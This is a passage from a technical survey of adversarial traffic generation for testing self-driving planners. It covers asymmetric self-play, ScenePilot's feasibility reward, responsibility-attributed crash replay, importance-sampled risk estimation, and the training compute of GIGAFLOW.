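If the solution is as realistic as the crash, the teacher cannot make the student crash more often than the teacher itself does. At a true equilibrium, the teacher has no realistic, avoidable crashes left to find in its student. It is then useful for testing other planners only if they have weaknesses that the student no longer has.

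### Training without reinforcement learning

Asymmetric self-play is usually a reinforcement learning method, but Zhang and colleagues trained both networks by differentiating the whole simulation. They replaced the yes-or-no crash with a smooth loss. The program covers each car with five circles and finds the closest pair of circles between two cars. If the radii are r₁ and r₂ and the centres are d apart, the loss is

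max(0, r₁ + r₂ + 0.2 − d).

With radii of one metre, the loss is 0.7 when the centres are 1.5 metres apart and zero from 2.2 metres outwards, so it does not guide an attacker until the attacker is almost touching its victim. Zhang and colleagues therefore assign each attacker a target and add a second loss that draws it closer. They also average the collision loss over time, so a long, deep overlap scores higher than a brief touch, though a tester would count each as one crash.

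The theorem's proof requires only that the crash cost is never negative, so it still holds after the smoothing. The proof does not cover the loss that draws attackers towards their targets.

The cars move according to the bicycle model, and the networks output steering and acceleration values directly instead of sampling them. Every step is therefore differentiable, so the program can trace the final loss back through the whole rollout, a method called backpropagation through time. A highway rollout lasts ten seconds at two steps per second, so the calculation covers 20 steps of motion and 20 decisions by each network. The program must differentiate the student to calculate how a slightly earlier cut-in by the teacher would have changed the student's braking, and how that braking would have changed the gap.

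### Putting a black box in the loop

If a black-box planner replaced the student, the program could still differentiate C_solo, because the teacher drives every car in the solo run. In the mixed run, it could not compute the derivative of the planner's response. The tester could treat that response as constant, as Hanselmann and colleagues did, and differentiate only the attackers' own motion.

Alternatively, the tester could use a policy gradient for the mixed run, with an adversary that chooses its actions partly at random. The tester could then drop the smooth loss and count real crashes.

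The main drawback is that the reward is rarer. An adversary in training might make the planner crash in one rollout in 100, and the demonstrator might survive half of those scenes. Then only one pair of rollouts in 200 has an avoidable crash, so the tester would need about twice as many planner queries as with a plain crash reward. The solo runs do not query the planner, so they add little time if the planner is the slow part.

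*Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest reinforcement learning counterpart. It uses PPO to train a teacher that drives the traffic at CARLA intersections, and the teacher needs only the student's driving reward, not its gradients. A difficulty setting λ ranges from 1, where the traffic helps the student, to −1, where it obstructs the student. Each car's reward combines the student's reward, which counts for less as distance increases, with a reward for the car's own driving. At λ = −1, a car five metres from the student receives −0.61 times the student's reward plus 0.04 times its own. At 15 metres, the weights are −0.01 and 0.10.

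The two networks take turns training. The student moves to harder traffic when it succeeds in more than 75 per cent of episodes and to easier traffic when it succeeds in fewer than 25 per cent. The reward does not require a scene to be solvable, although the difficulty setting limits how long the student stays in scenes it cannot handle.

In ordinary scripted traffic at intersections neither student had seen, the curriculum student collided in 21 per cent of episodes, and a student trained only in scripted traffic collided in 3 per cent. The curriculum student drove faster, at 2.2 metres per second against 1.35, and never ran out of time. The other student ran out of time in 18 per cent of episodes, often because it waited for the intersection to empty. In the hardest traffic, the two collided in 58 and 59 per cent of episodes. Without a demonstrator, nobody can tell how many of those collisions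 were avoidable.

### Results on dangerous highway scenes

Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on just over 1,000 recorded highway scenes. They then tested the student, without further training, on about 100 hand-designed dangerous scenes, in which scripted cars cut in aggressively, braked hard or stood on the shoulder. The table compares their training method with five others for the same network. The last column gives the average distance between where a simulated car ended up and where the recorded car did.

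| Training method | Collisions, dangerous scenes (%) | Collisions, ordinary highway (%) | Distance from recorded end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded driving | 40.41 | 1.88 | 5.70 |
| Imitation, with extra training on failed scenes | 27.75 | 4.34 | 6.46 |
| Imitation plus a collision penalty | 26.69 | 0.37 | 5.83 |
| Symmetric self-play with PPO | 13.65 | 0.99 | 20.2 |
| KING, adapted for training | 12.65 | 1.42 | 5.80 |
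| Asymmetric self-play | 8.16 | 0.00 | 5.76 |

Asymmetric self-play improves greatly on imitation, but its lead over KING is only four or five scenes in a hundred. With three training runs per method, that lead is about two and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The symmetric baseline learned from the same small set of starting scenes with a hand-written reward, so its score is weak evidence about self-play at GIGAFLOW's scale. On Argoverse 2, a public dataset of city scenes, asymmetric self-play again had the lowest collision rate, 0.24 per cent against 0.33 for imitation with a collision penalty. Increasing the weight of that penalty did not match the teacher's effect.

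Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. In these runs the full system collided in 8.78 per cent of dangerous scenes instead of 8.16, a difference within the variation between runs.

| Version of the teacher | Collisions, dangerous scenes (%) | Collisions, ordinary highway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.78 | 0.00 |
| No solvability term | 2.14 | 1.75 |
| No realism term | 18.62 | 2.33 |
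| Neither term | 16.37 | 2.48 |
| Three-player variant without replay | 12.4 | 0.09 |
| Replay without the three-player variant | 12.4 | 0.07 |
| Neither restriction | 1.3 | 0.29 |

Removing the realism term worsened performance in dangerous scenes the most, because the attacks became too extreme to teach the students anything useful about those scenes. The students that collided least in dangerous scenes had teachers with no solvability term or with neither restriction on cheating. Both kinds of teacher produced scenes with no way out, and their students became too cautious. The student trained without the solvability term made extreme evasive manoeuvres in ordinary traffic and deviated more from the recorded drivers.

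Training on scenes where a crash is unavoidable can have this effect because every action ends in the same large penalty. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Attacks to Curricula* that the driver then gets no signal about which action was better and falls back on general caution. The case for the solvability term therefore rests on ordinary driving, since a developer who looked only at the dangerous scenes would have chosen a worse driver.

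### Transfer to two lidar-based systems

Zhang and colleagues then used the trained teacher to generate training data for two systems that were not part of its training. Both use lidar data to drive. One detects other vehicles as boxes and predicts their paths, while the other estimates which parts of the road will be occupied. Each then chooses the lowest-cost path from a set of candidates, and training adjusts how the costs are weighted.

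The teacher, with no further training, targeted an ego vehicle driven by an expert planner instead of by one of the lidar systems. The expert had perfect knowledge of the other cars' positions and plans. A simulator generated the matching lidar data, and the two lidar systems learned from the recordings to prefer the expert's path. Using the expert saved computation because the lidar systems did not have to run while the scenes were being made.

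| Training data | Boxes: collisions (%) | Boxes: goals reached (%) | Occupancy: collisions (%) | Occupancy: goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded highway driving | 58.3 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 31.2 |
| KING attacks | 6.2 | 83.1 | 50.9 | 38.7 |
| Teacher's scenes | 0.0 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| The dangerous test scenes themselves | 0.0 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 64.2 |

These figures come from the dangerous scenes. Training on the teacher's scenes eliminated collisions for both systems, which did at least as well as when they trained directly on the test scenes. With zero collisions in about 100 scenes, the true rate on similar scenes could still be up to about 3 per cent.

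The occupancy system became safer but made less progress. It failed to reach its goal legally and safely in more than a third of dangerous scenes. On ordinary highways, it covered 300 metres, compared with 460 for the same system trained on recorded driving and 483 for the expert. KING's attacks helped the box system nearly as much as the teacher's did but hardly changed the occupancy system. Zhang and colleagues suggest that KING, which optimises each scene separately, gets stuck on poorer attacks that the teacher learned to avoid.

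The experiment shows that the teacher's scenes are good training material, but it does not measure how often the teacher can make an unfamiliar planner crash, which is what a black-box tester would want to know. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* provides more direct evidence by testing a fixed adversary against replacement planners, although that adversary did not come from asymmetric self-play.

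### When the student stops learning

Zhang and colleagues also froze the student while the teacher kept training. When the student was still learning, it kept improving on the dangerous scenes, and the teacher's return levelled off because each weakness the teacher found soon disappeared. When the student was frozen, the teacher's return kept rising because the teacher could exploit the same weaknesses indefinitely. But the teacher ended up driving worse than it did after joint training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the weaker incentive to make scenes harder.

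A black-box planner that never changes is like the frozen student, so an adversary's rising success rate against it is poor evidence that the adversary has become a better attacker. Similarly, the Go adversary that beat KataGo still lost to amateurs.

The demonstrator's skill also matters, because a scene counts as solvable only if the demonstrator can solve it. Training puts little pressure on it to improve while easy attacks still earn a reward. If it stays mediocre, the crashes that pass this test are convincing failures, since even a mediocre driver could have avoided them. But the search will reject harder scenes that only a very good driver could survive, and a strong planner may fail mainly in those.

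A tester could address this by keeping a student in training alongside the frozen planner. The student would push the teacher towards harder scenes, and the tester would occasionally run the planner in them. The tester could also use a separately trained strong driver as the demonstrator. Neither approach has been tested in this setting, and the finding comes from one experiment in which the student was a network that the teacher could differentiate through.

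### A successor that rewards confusion

No independent replication of the Waabi results appears to have been published. The nearest successor, *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), removes the demonstrator. It trains one network with PPO to drive 32 agents in each scene. Half of them, chosen at random, are probing agents, which earn an extra reward for making their neighbours unsure what to do.

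To measure uncertainty, the program runs the network five times with random parts switched off and checks how much its outputs vary. A probing agent's reward is the average rise in uncertainty among its three nearest neighbours since the last step. If their uncertainties go from 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.16, 0.20 and 0.33, the reward is 0.03. Because the reward depends on the rise, an agent gains nothing by staying close to a driver that is already uncertain. Uncertainty was a reasonable guide to danger, since the most uncertain agents failed 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain.

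This method does not require that a crash be avoidable. The only restraint on probing agents is that they keep the ordinary driving reward, so they lose reward when they crash. Marvi and colleagues add the probing reward only halfway through training, so that every agent learns to drive before any agent starts to disrupt the others.

The resulting driver scored 99.41 per cent on Waymo scenes, slightly better than the 99.29 of a driver trained by plain self-play. On nuPlan scenes, which neither had trained on, it scored 99.12 against 97.97. But its collision rate on Waymo was higher, at 2.25 per cent against 1.92. A version with GIGAFLOW-style reward weights scored 94.70 on Waymo. The scores are hard to interpret because Marvi and colleagues define the score as reaching the goal without a collision, yet on nuPlan they report a score of 99.12 alongside collisions in 9.53 per cent of runs. The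 two figures must count collisions differently.

A tester could not train probing agents directly against a black-box planner, because the training requires measuring the planner's uncertainty by switching off parts of its network. Agents trained against a stand-in could still be run against the black-box planner, but Marvi and colleagues set every agent to ordinary driving for their tests, so it is unknown how well the probing agents would expose another planner's mistakes.

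## Which crashes count as failures of the planner?

An adversary rewarded only for crashes learns to ram the ego vehicle, as Wachi's did, because ramming works against every planner. Testers learn very little from such crashes for the same reason. A crash is evidence against a planner only if a better planner would have been less likely to crash in the same scene. Testers therefore need a way to tell avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

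### Could the car have braked in time?

Suppose the adversary cuts in g metres ahead of the ego vehicle and then holds its speed, while the ego vehicle closes on it at v metres per second. The planner takes 0.5 seconds to react, and the car can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared (m/s²). The gap shrinks by 0.5v before braking starts, and the ego vehicle must lose its closing speed in the space that remains. The braking it needs is

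a = v² / (2 · (g − 0.5v)).

With a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, 7.5 metres remain after the reaction time, and the ego vehicle needs to brake at only 1.7 m/s², so a crash is the planner's failure. With a gap of 8 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, only 3 metres remain, and the vehicle would need to brake at 16.7 m/s², about twice its limit, so braking cannot prevent the crash. At that closing speed, the vehicle needs a gap of at least 11.25 metres to stop in time, 5 for the reaction time and 6.25 for braking.

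An adversary that earns reward for every crash will learn to cut in closer than 11.25 metres, where the ego vehicle can't avoid a crash by braking. At 12 metres, the ego vehicle would crash only if its planner took longer than about 0.58 seconds to react.

The boundary also depends on what the other car does next. The table shows the same cut-in under four sets of assumptions, with the ego vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second and the other car at 15.

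| Assumptions | Gap needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| Other car holds its speed; planner reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² | 11.25 |
| Other car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s²; planner as above | 37.5 |
| Other car brakes to a stop at 4 m/s²; planner reacts at once and brakes at 3 m/s² | 76 |
| Other car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s²; ego vehicle speeds up at 2 m/s² for 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² | 83 |

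The third row uses the settings of ScenePilot, the attack method described below. The fourth row applies illustrative numbers to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye that defines the gap a careful driver should keep. Keeping a smaller gap is unsafe, but a crash may still be avoidable. A crash after a 20-metre cut-in is the planner's failure if the other car held its speed, but braking could not have prevented it if the other car stopped hard.

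### Feasibility in the reward

Ruan and colleagues' ScenePilot trains an adversary to find scenes where the ego vehicle could physically avoid a crash but its planner fails to. It gives every step of a rollout two scores. The first, φ, is the collision risk, which a small network learns to estimate during training.

The second score, σ, measures whether escape is still physically possible. The method calculates how much room the ego vehicle needs along the road and across it, and compares this with the room it has. It also allows for the distance the car could gain by moving along one axis before the collision on the other. If the remaining shortfalls, as fractions of the room needed, are x and y, then

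σ = 1 − √(x² + y²).

Shortfalls of 0.5 in both directions give σ = 0.29, so the ego vehicle can still escape. Shortfalls of 0.8 give σ = −0.13, so the method treats the crash as unavoidable.

The adversary learns with PPO to maximise risk while keeping σ above a threshold, ε. Ruan and colleagues apply this limit at every step because, if training penalised only a low average σ, an adversary could make up for a few impossible moments with many harmless ones. Whenever σ is below ε now or will be at the next step, the update rewards only a return to feasible driving.

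The threshold determines how much room the adversary must leave. Training cycles through eight levels, from 0 to 0.35. In the scenarios that Ruan and colleagues report, the collision rate fell as the threshold rose. It was 37.6 per cent for thresholds up to 0.1, 25.8 per cent from 0.1 to 0.2, 10.7 per cent from 0.2 to 0.3, 7.0 per cent from 0.3 to 0.35, and zero at 0.35.

On SafeBench, a set of eight traffic situations in CARLA, ScenePilot's scenes led to collisions in 89.3 per cent of runs, against 83.1 per cent for ChatScene, the strongest of seven rival methods. In red-light scenes, using the risk score alone produced collisions in 37 per cent of runs, the feasibility score alone in 75 per cent, and both together in 93 per cent. ScenePilot's scenes also had fewer physically impossible steps than ChatScene's. Fine-tuning a driving policy on ScenePilot's scenes reduced that policy's collisions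 on new routes.

These collision rates come from very simple planners. Each observed four numbers, only one of which described other traffic, by showing whether a vehicle was in front. Ruan and colleagues also kept only the ten most dangerous runs on each route, so 89.3 per cent does not measure how often the adversary succeeds. In left-turn scenes built against CARLA's Autopilot, ScenePilot caused collisions in 11 per cent of Autopilot's runs and 16 per cent of those by TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data. KING, the gradient-based method of Hanselmann and colleagues, caused collisions in 9 per cent of Autopilot's runs and 4 per cent of TransFuser's.

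Ruan and colleagues used σ both to train the adversary and to check its scenes, so the check depends on the same assumptions as the training. They assume that the ego vehicle brakes at no more than 3 m/s² and reacts instantly. If the other car holds its speed, the weaker braking makes this limit stricter than the earlier example at high closing speeds. At 10 m/s, the minimum gap is 16.7 metres instead of 11.25. Below a closing speed of about 4.8 m/s, the missing reaction time matters more, and the limit allows gaps too short for a planner with a half-second delay to stop.

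### Rerunning the crash with another driver

A tester can also sort crashes afterwards. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* describes a system called CARS that replays each crash with the adversary's path unchanged and a reference driver in the planner's place. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the crash counts as the planner's failure.

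The main reference driver is the "careful and competent" human driver in United Nations Regulation 157, which sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems. The other two are a Japanese version of that driver and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The three differ mainly in how quickly and how hard they brake.

The researchers applied the same test to three other ways of generating crashes: the search by Rempe and colleagues, a steered diffusion model called SafeSim, and a rule-based method that sends a car to intercept the ego vehicle. The table gives the percentage of each method's crashes that each reference driver avoided.

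| Source of the crashes | UN driver | Japanese driver | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rempe and colleagues' search | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| SafeSim | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Rule-based interception | 21.1 | 36.4 | 15.0 |
| CARS | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |

A raw crash count would therefore have overstated the planner's failures about fourteenfold for the first method and hardly at all for CARS. All three reference drivers avoided 73.8 per cent of the CARS crashes, and none avoided 2.2 per cent. Whether the other 24 per cent count as planner failures depends on which driver the tester chooses. The CARS reward contains no term for fault. It rewards the adversary for approaching steadily and then colliding, which leaves a competent driver time to respond.

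The UN driver stays on the ego vehicle's recorded path and changes only its speed, so it cannot steer around an obstacle. Some crashes that a real driver could avoid therefore count as unavoidable. This may partly explain why the UN driver avoided only 57.5 per cent of crashes with the same adversary on roundabouts. The test also holds the adversary's path fixed, although a live adversary might have responded to earlier braking. The Waabi teacher's solvability test, described above, has the same problem.

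In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewind the simulation to one human reaction time before the crash. They then rerun it, changing only the ego vehicle's driver and keeping every car's policy active so that the other cars can react.

They try two changes. The first searches for other settings of the same planner that would have avoided the crash. This also gives engineers values to try, though a black-box planner may have no adjustable settings. The second replaces the planner with a policy that always chooses the action with the lowest estimated chance of a collision.

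Every crash becomes unavoidable just before impact, so what the test can find depends on how far the tester rewinds. For this reason, Ruan and colleagues exclude the last 0.8 seconds before a collision when they count impossible steps. With a short rewind, the test shows whether the planner could have escaped at the last moment. In the 8-metre cut-in it could not have escaped, but a planner that noticed the other car drifting towards its lane two seconds earlier might have slowed in time. With a long rewind, the test counts such crashes as failures, but the substitute driver also has time to behave so differently that the dangerous situation never develops.

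### Searching for a way out

A reference driver can show only what that driver would have done. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) instead presents AIProbe, a tool that generates thousands of varied tasks and searches each one for any sequence of actions that succeeds, using the simulator but not the agent under test. The fault lies with the agent if it fails a task for which the search found a safe solution, and with the task if no solution exists.

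In a maze game with lava tiles, an agent with a correct model of the game failed on about 6,800 of 10,000 tasks. The search found that all of those tasks were impossible, so the agent had made no mistakes. When Mehta and colleagues removed the lava from the agent's model, it failed on about 2,100 solvable tasks.

The method works less well as the simulation becomes more complex. In the video game Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks. The method could not be used on a simulated walking robot because the physics engine does not always give the same result for the same actions. Mehta and colleagues tested five settings, including aircraft collision avoidance, but did not test a driving simulator.

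A driver who chooses one of five actions at each of 40 steps has about 10²⁸ possible sequences. Limiting the driver to four decisions leaves 625, which a simulator can try quickly. Finding one sequence that avoids the crash proves that the crash was avoidable. If none of the 625 does, a finer search might still find one, so crashes with no known escape are best kept in a separate, undecided group rather than counted as unavoidable.

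The search also has an unfair advantage because it can simulate a sequence of actions, then go back and try another. It might brake before the adversary gives any sign of cutting in, which no real driver would do. A fairer test would let the escape begin no sooner than one reaction time after the adversary's manoeuvre becomes visible.

### Realistic traffic and rules on fault

Adaptive stress testing, like other methods that penalise unrealistic driving, steers an adversary away from the wildest attacks. But even a likely crash may not be the planner's fault, as two of Koren and colleagues' three scenes showed. Conversely, a careful planner would have avoided some crashes that follow very unusual driving.

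Some methods reject unrealistic attacks. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) discards attacks that break traffic rules or exceed a car's physical limits, and allows only one car to hit the ego vehicle, though up to two others may hem it in. Against an ego vehicle that replays a recorded drive, the rule and physical limits barely lower the attack success rate, from 92.60 to 92.40 per cent. But they check only whether the attackers' movements are possible, so three cars can obey every limit and still leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid a crash.

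A crash can be another driver's fault and still be one the planner could have avoided. If a car runs a red light in plain view, its driver is at fault, but a planner that made no attempt to brake has also failed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers this case with a separate rule that a driver must avoid a collision if they can do so without causing another.

Fault labels are still useful because they help identify crashes caused by the simulator. *AETHER* (2026) describes tests of four end-to-end driving systems on the same reconstructed scenes, first with replayed cars and then with cars that could react. With reactive traffic, the not-at-fault collision rate fell by 28 percentage points, while the at-fault rate rose by 4 points, which was within the margin of error. In the replayed traffic, 98 per cent of the 200 not-at-fault collisions between vehicles were rear-end crashes. The ego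 vehicle had braked sharply just before only 6 per cent of the 200, so sudden braking does not explain most of them. Counting every collision would therefore have made the planners appear much safer in reactive traffic, although the planners themselves had not changed.

### How labels changed GIGAFLOW's record

The GIGAFLOW driving policy collided 187 times in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision. They attributed 104 (55.6 per cent) to scripted cars that made a crash unavoidable, for example by swerving straight into the ego vehicle. In another 78 (41.7 per cent), the ego vehicle was already touching something, usually a pedestrian, when the scene began. They judged the remaining five (2.7 per cent) avoidable and the policy's fault.

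The collision rate is one scene in 236 if every crash counts, but about one in 8,800 if only those five count. On nuPlan, the same review found no planner failures among 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two from other cars that ran traffic lights.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged their own policy and describe no reference driver or search that could have confirmed their verdicts. They published videos of the collisions, so others can check the verdicts. The result is sensitive to small disagreements. If an outside reviewer decided that one in ten of the 104 crashes with scripted cars was avoidable, the number of failures would triple, from 5 to 15. The 78 scenes that began in a collision are much harder to dispute.

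### An adversary's crash rate is not a road crash rate

Estimating risk is a separate task from finding faults. An adversary's raw crash rate can't be used as a risk estimate, because the adversary makes dangerous events more common than they are in ordinary traffic. A risk estimate must also include unavoidable crashes, because passengers are hurt in those too.

Importance sampling connects the two tasks. The tester makes dangerous behaviour more common than in real traffic, then weights each crash by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test.

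Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 encounter in 1,000 on the road, and the planner crashes in 2 per cent of them and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. If the tester makes the adversary cut in half the time, 10,000 rollouts contain about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The raw crash rate is 1 per cent, 500 times too high. But each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the corrected estimate is

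100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002,

which is the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million rollouts to see 100 crashes, so the adversary has made the test 500 times as efficient with no loss of accuracy.

The method is unbiased only if the test can produce every kind of crash that real traffic can. Suppose sudden braking causes 0.00002 crashes per encounter and other causes add another 0.00002. If the adversary never brakes suddenly, the estimate is 0.00002 when the true rate is 0.00004. The error would not show up in the statistics, because the estimate would look just as precise. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one safeguard, which builds the sampling distribution around the most likely scene in each group of dangerous scenes. An adversary that repeats one attack is therefore a poor basis for a risk estimate unless the tester mixes it with ordinary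 traffic.

Long rollouts are also a problem because the weight is a product with one factor per decision. If the adversary doubles the probability of the action taken at each of 40 steps, the weight is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Most rollouts then contribute almost nothing, and a few with unusually large weights determine the estimate.

### How Feng and colleagues corrected for the adversary

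*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan et al., 2021) reduced this problem by leaving most of the traffic alone and attacking only occasionally. Its method relied on hand-written rules, which *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun et al., 2023) replaced with a learned policy.

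In the later version, traffic normally follows a model of human driving built from recorded data. At each dangerous moment, the program picks the car that poses the greatest threat, and a neural network sets the probability that this car attacks. Few factors in the weight differ from 1 because only a few decisions differ from ordinary traffic.

The network's reward is zero for a rollout without a crash. For a rollout with a crash, the reward is minus the product of two importance weights, one for the policy it is learning and one for the policy that collected the data. A large weight means that the test samples that crash too rarely, so this reward trains the network to make the estimate less variable rather than to maximise crashes.

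To learn from such rare events, Feng and colleagues discard every step at which a crash was not imminent and join the rest. They first tried this on an easier task, in which the adversary only maximised crashes. Removing 99.3 per cent of the steps let the adversary learn, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward made no progress.

The test of the finished system used 400-metre rollouts on a simulated two-lane highway. The planner crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 adversarial rollouts, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in natural traffic, so the raw adversarial rate was about 20,000 times the natural one. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the test, both overall and for each type of crash. The natural-traffic figure is based on only about 37 crashes in 234 million rollouts, so the comparison could not have detected a small bias.

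Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took about 190 million rollouts with natural traffic and about 91,000 with the learned traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. On trips of 25 kilometres, the reduction was about 940-fold. The same adversary also gave an accurate estimate for a second planner without further training.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks while a simulator supplied virtual traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, which they calculate is about 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. They measured these speed-ups in test runs, excluding the computing used to train the adversary.

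When the adversary learned from its own rollouts, its crash rate rose steadily during training, but the finished system underestimated the true crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy. An adversary can therefore become worse at measuring risk even as it causes more crashes.

Even an unbiased estimate is only as accurate as the traffic model behind it. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a learned model meant to reproduce real rates of crashes and near misses, but its developers warn that people may drive differently around an autonomous car. If real drivers cut in front of a cautious autonomous car twice as often as the model assumes, the cut-in estimate will be half the true value, and running more rollouts won't correct it.

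### When the adversary finds nothing

An adversary that causes no crashes provides some evidence, but only about the attacks it tried. If the planner in the importance-sampling example had survived all 5,000 cut-ins, a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials, would put its chance of crashing in such a cut-in below 0.06 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Cut-ins occur in 1 in 1,000 encounters on the road, so they would cause a crash in at most about 1 in 1.7 million encounters. The test would provide no evidence about sudden braking or a pedestrian behind a parked van.

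The restrictions that make crashes fair can also hide a planner's failures. ScenePilot caused no crashes at a threshold of 0.35, because the adversary had to leave so much room that even a simple planner avoided it. A tester who saw only that setting might have concluded that the planner was safe, although it crashed often when the adversary came closer.

A lack of crashes can also mean that the adversary never learned to attack. Testers can check for this by running the same training against a planner with a known fault, such as braking half a second late. If the adversary misses that fault, its failure to crash the real planner is little evidence that the planner is safe. If it finds the fault, the method can detect faults of that size and kind.

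The planted fault has to matter in the scenes the adversary can create. Mehta and colleagues gave their agents deliberate defects, such as missing information about nearby objects, and in most settings failures on solvable tasks rose sharply. In the aircraft simulation, the number of failures fell because the defective agents flew faster and left the danger area sooner.

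## How much computing does this training need?

If a tester trains an adversary, retrains it after each planner update and repeats the process on a planner with a planted fault, each training run needs its own computing. Simulating traffic and training the adversary now take little computing, but running somebody else's planner inside the simulation still takes a lot.

### From two billion steps to a trillion

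Qiu and colleagues trained each of their adversaries for 10 million agent steps, and Sharif and Marijan trained theirs for fewer than 60,000. Both figures are for single attackers in small settings. A policy that has to drive in any scene among other learning agents needs far more training.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained one shared policy for 2 billion agent steps in 24 hours on a single GPU. The policy controlled up to 64 agents per scene and trained on 800 scenes at a time, drawn from 10,000 recorded Waymo scenes. Each agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the recorded driver's end point and lost 0.5 for a collision or for leaving the road. In 10,000 scenes not used in training, on average 99.8 per cent of agents reached their goals, 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road.

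Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the GIGAFLOW policy for more than a trillion agent steps, during which its agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres. The run took just under ten days on eight GPUs. Each GIGAFLOW step covers 0.3 seconds of driving, compared with 0.1 seconds in the smaller run, so GIGAFLOW's training amounts to about 9,500 years of driving and the smaller run's to about 6. GIGAFLOW used roughly 1,800 GPU-hours and the smaller run about 24, a much narrower gap than in driving time.

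The GIGAFLOW run cost under $5 per million kilometres at public cloud prices, or less than $8,000 in total. This excludes the numerous earlier policies that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained to a high standard to find faults in the simulator. Some faults show up only at the end of a long run, when the policy hardly ever crashes and a rare programming error can cause most of the remaining crashes.

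With more training, the cars learned harder skills. On a test highway where an obstruction closed every lane but one, the cars left their lanes and crashed after 100 million steps of training. After a billion, they drove forward without colliding but could not merge across several lanes. They began to merge at 5 billion steps and did so reliably by 100 billion. In another test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights, and the cars succeeded reliably only after a trillion steps. An adversary that only has to cut in on a highway can probably stop training much earlier.

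### Why so many steps are affordable

These simulators track positions, as Waymax does, instead of rendering images. Wu and colleagues say that simulators that render the street, such as CARLA, run at tens of frames per second. Their own TerraZero simulator, which doesn't render images, exceeds a million agent steps per second.

Batching accounts for much of that speed. A GPU is fast when it applies one calculation to many numbers at once, so GIGAFLOW simulates 38,400 worlds in parallel in one program, with up to 150 agents in each. *SceneFactory* (2026) reports the time saved by batching in a simulator with more detailed vehicle physics. With 64 worlds and 1,024 cars, a version that looped over the cars one by one took 5.7 seconds per step. The batched version took 0.08 seconds for the observations, rewards and actions together, plus the time for the physics.

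Batching alone would still waste a lot of computation. Comparing every pair of 150 cars takes 11,175 checks, or 429 million across 38,400 worlds of that size, at every step. GIGAFLOW divides the map into grid cells and checks only cars that share a cell. It also computes in advance what the road looks like from each place on the map. The rollout buffer stores only the agents' positions, and the program rebuilds their observations when training needs them. The long time step also reduces computation, because a car that decides every 0.3 seconds makes a third as many decisions as one that decides every 0.1 seconds.

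One small network controls all the agents, so the GPU runs it once per step on all of them together. Twenty adversaries with separate networks would need 20 passes per step. GIGAFLOW uses 3 million parameters to choose actions and another 3 million for the critic. While collecting data, its eight GPUs compute 7.4 million decisions a second. The network that Cornelisse and colleagues trained has about 50,000 parameters.

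### Throwing away most of the data

GIGAFLOW learns from only about a fifth of the steps it simulates. To choose them, the training program calculates an advantage for each step, which measures how much better or worse the action turned out than the critic predicted. Holding a lane on an empty road has an advantage close to zero.

Advantage filtering discards such steps before the network learns from the batch. The program keeps a running average, M, of the largest advantage in each batch, ignoring signs:

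M ← 0.25 · (largest advantage in this batch) + 0.75 · M.

The program then drops every step whose advantage has an absolute value below 1 per cent of M. If M is 8 and the largest advantage in the new batch is 12, M becomes 9 and the program drops every step with an advantage between −0.09 and 0.09. Because the threshold is proportional to M, it works at any reward scale.

Early in the run, the filter removed more than 90 per cent of steps. Training sped up from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also found that the filtered policies were more robust.

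Removing four fifths of the data made training only 2.3 times as fast, because the program still has to simulate every step to find out which ones matter. A million steps took 1.89 seconds without the filter and 0.83 with it. If the filter cut the learning time by 80 per cent and changed nothing else, learning originally took about 1.32 of the 1.89 seconds, or 70 per cent. Filtering saves a lot of time when learning takes up most of the training time, as it did here, but very little when simulation does.

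### Whose speed figures to believe

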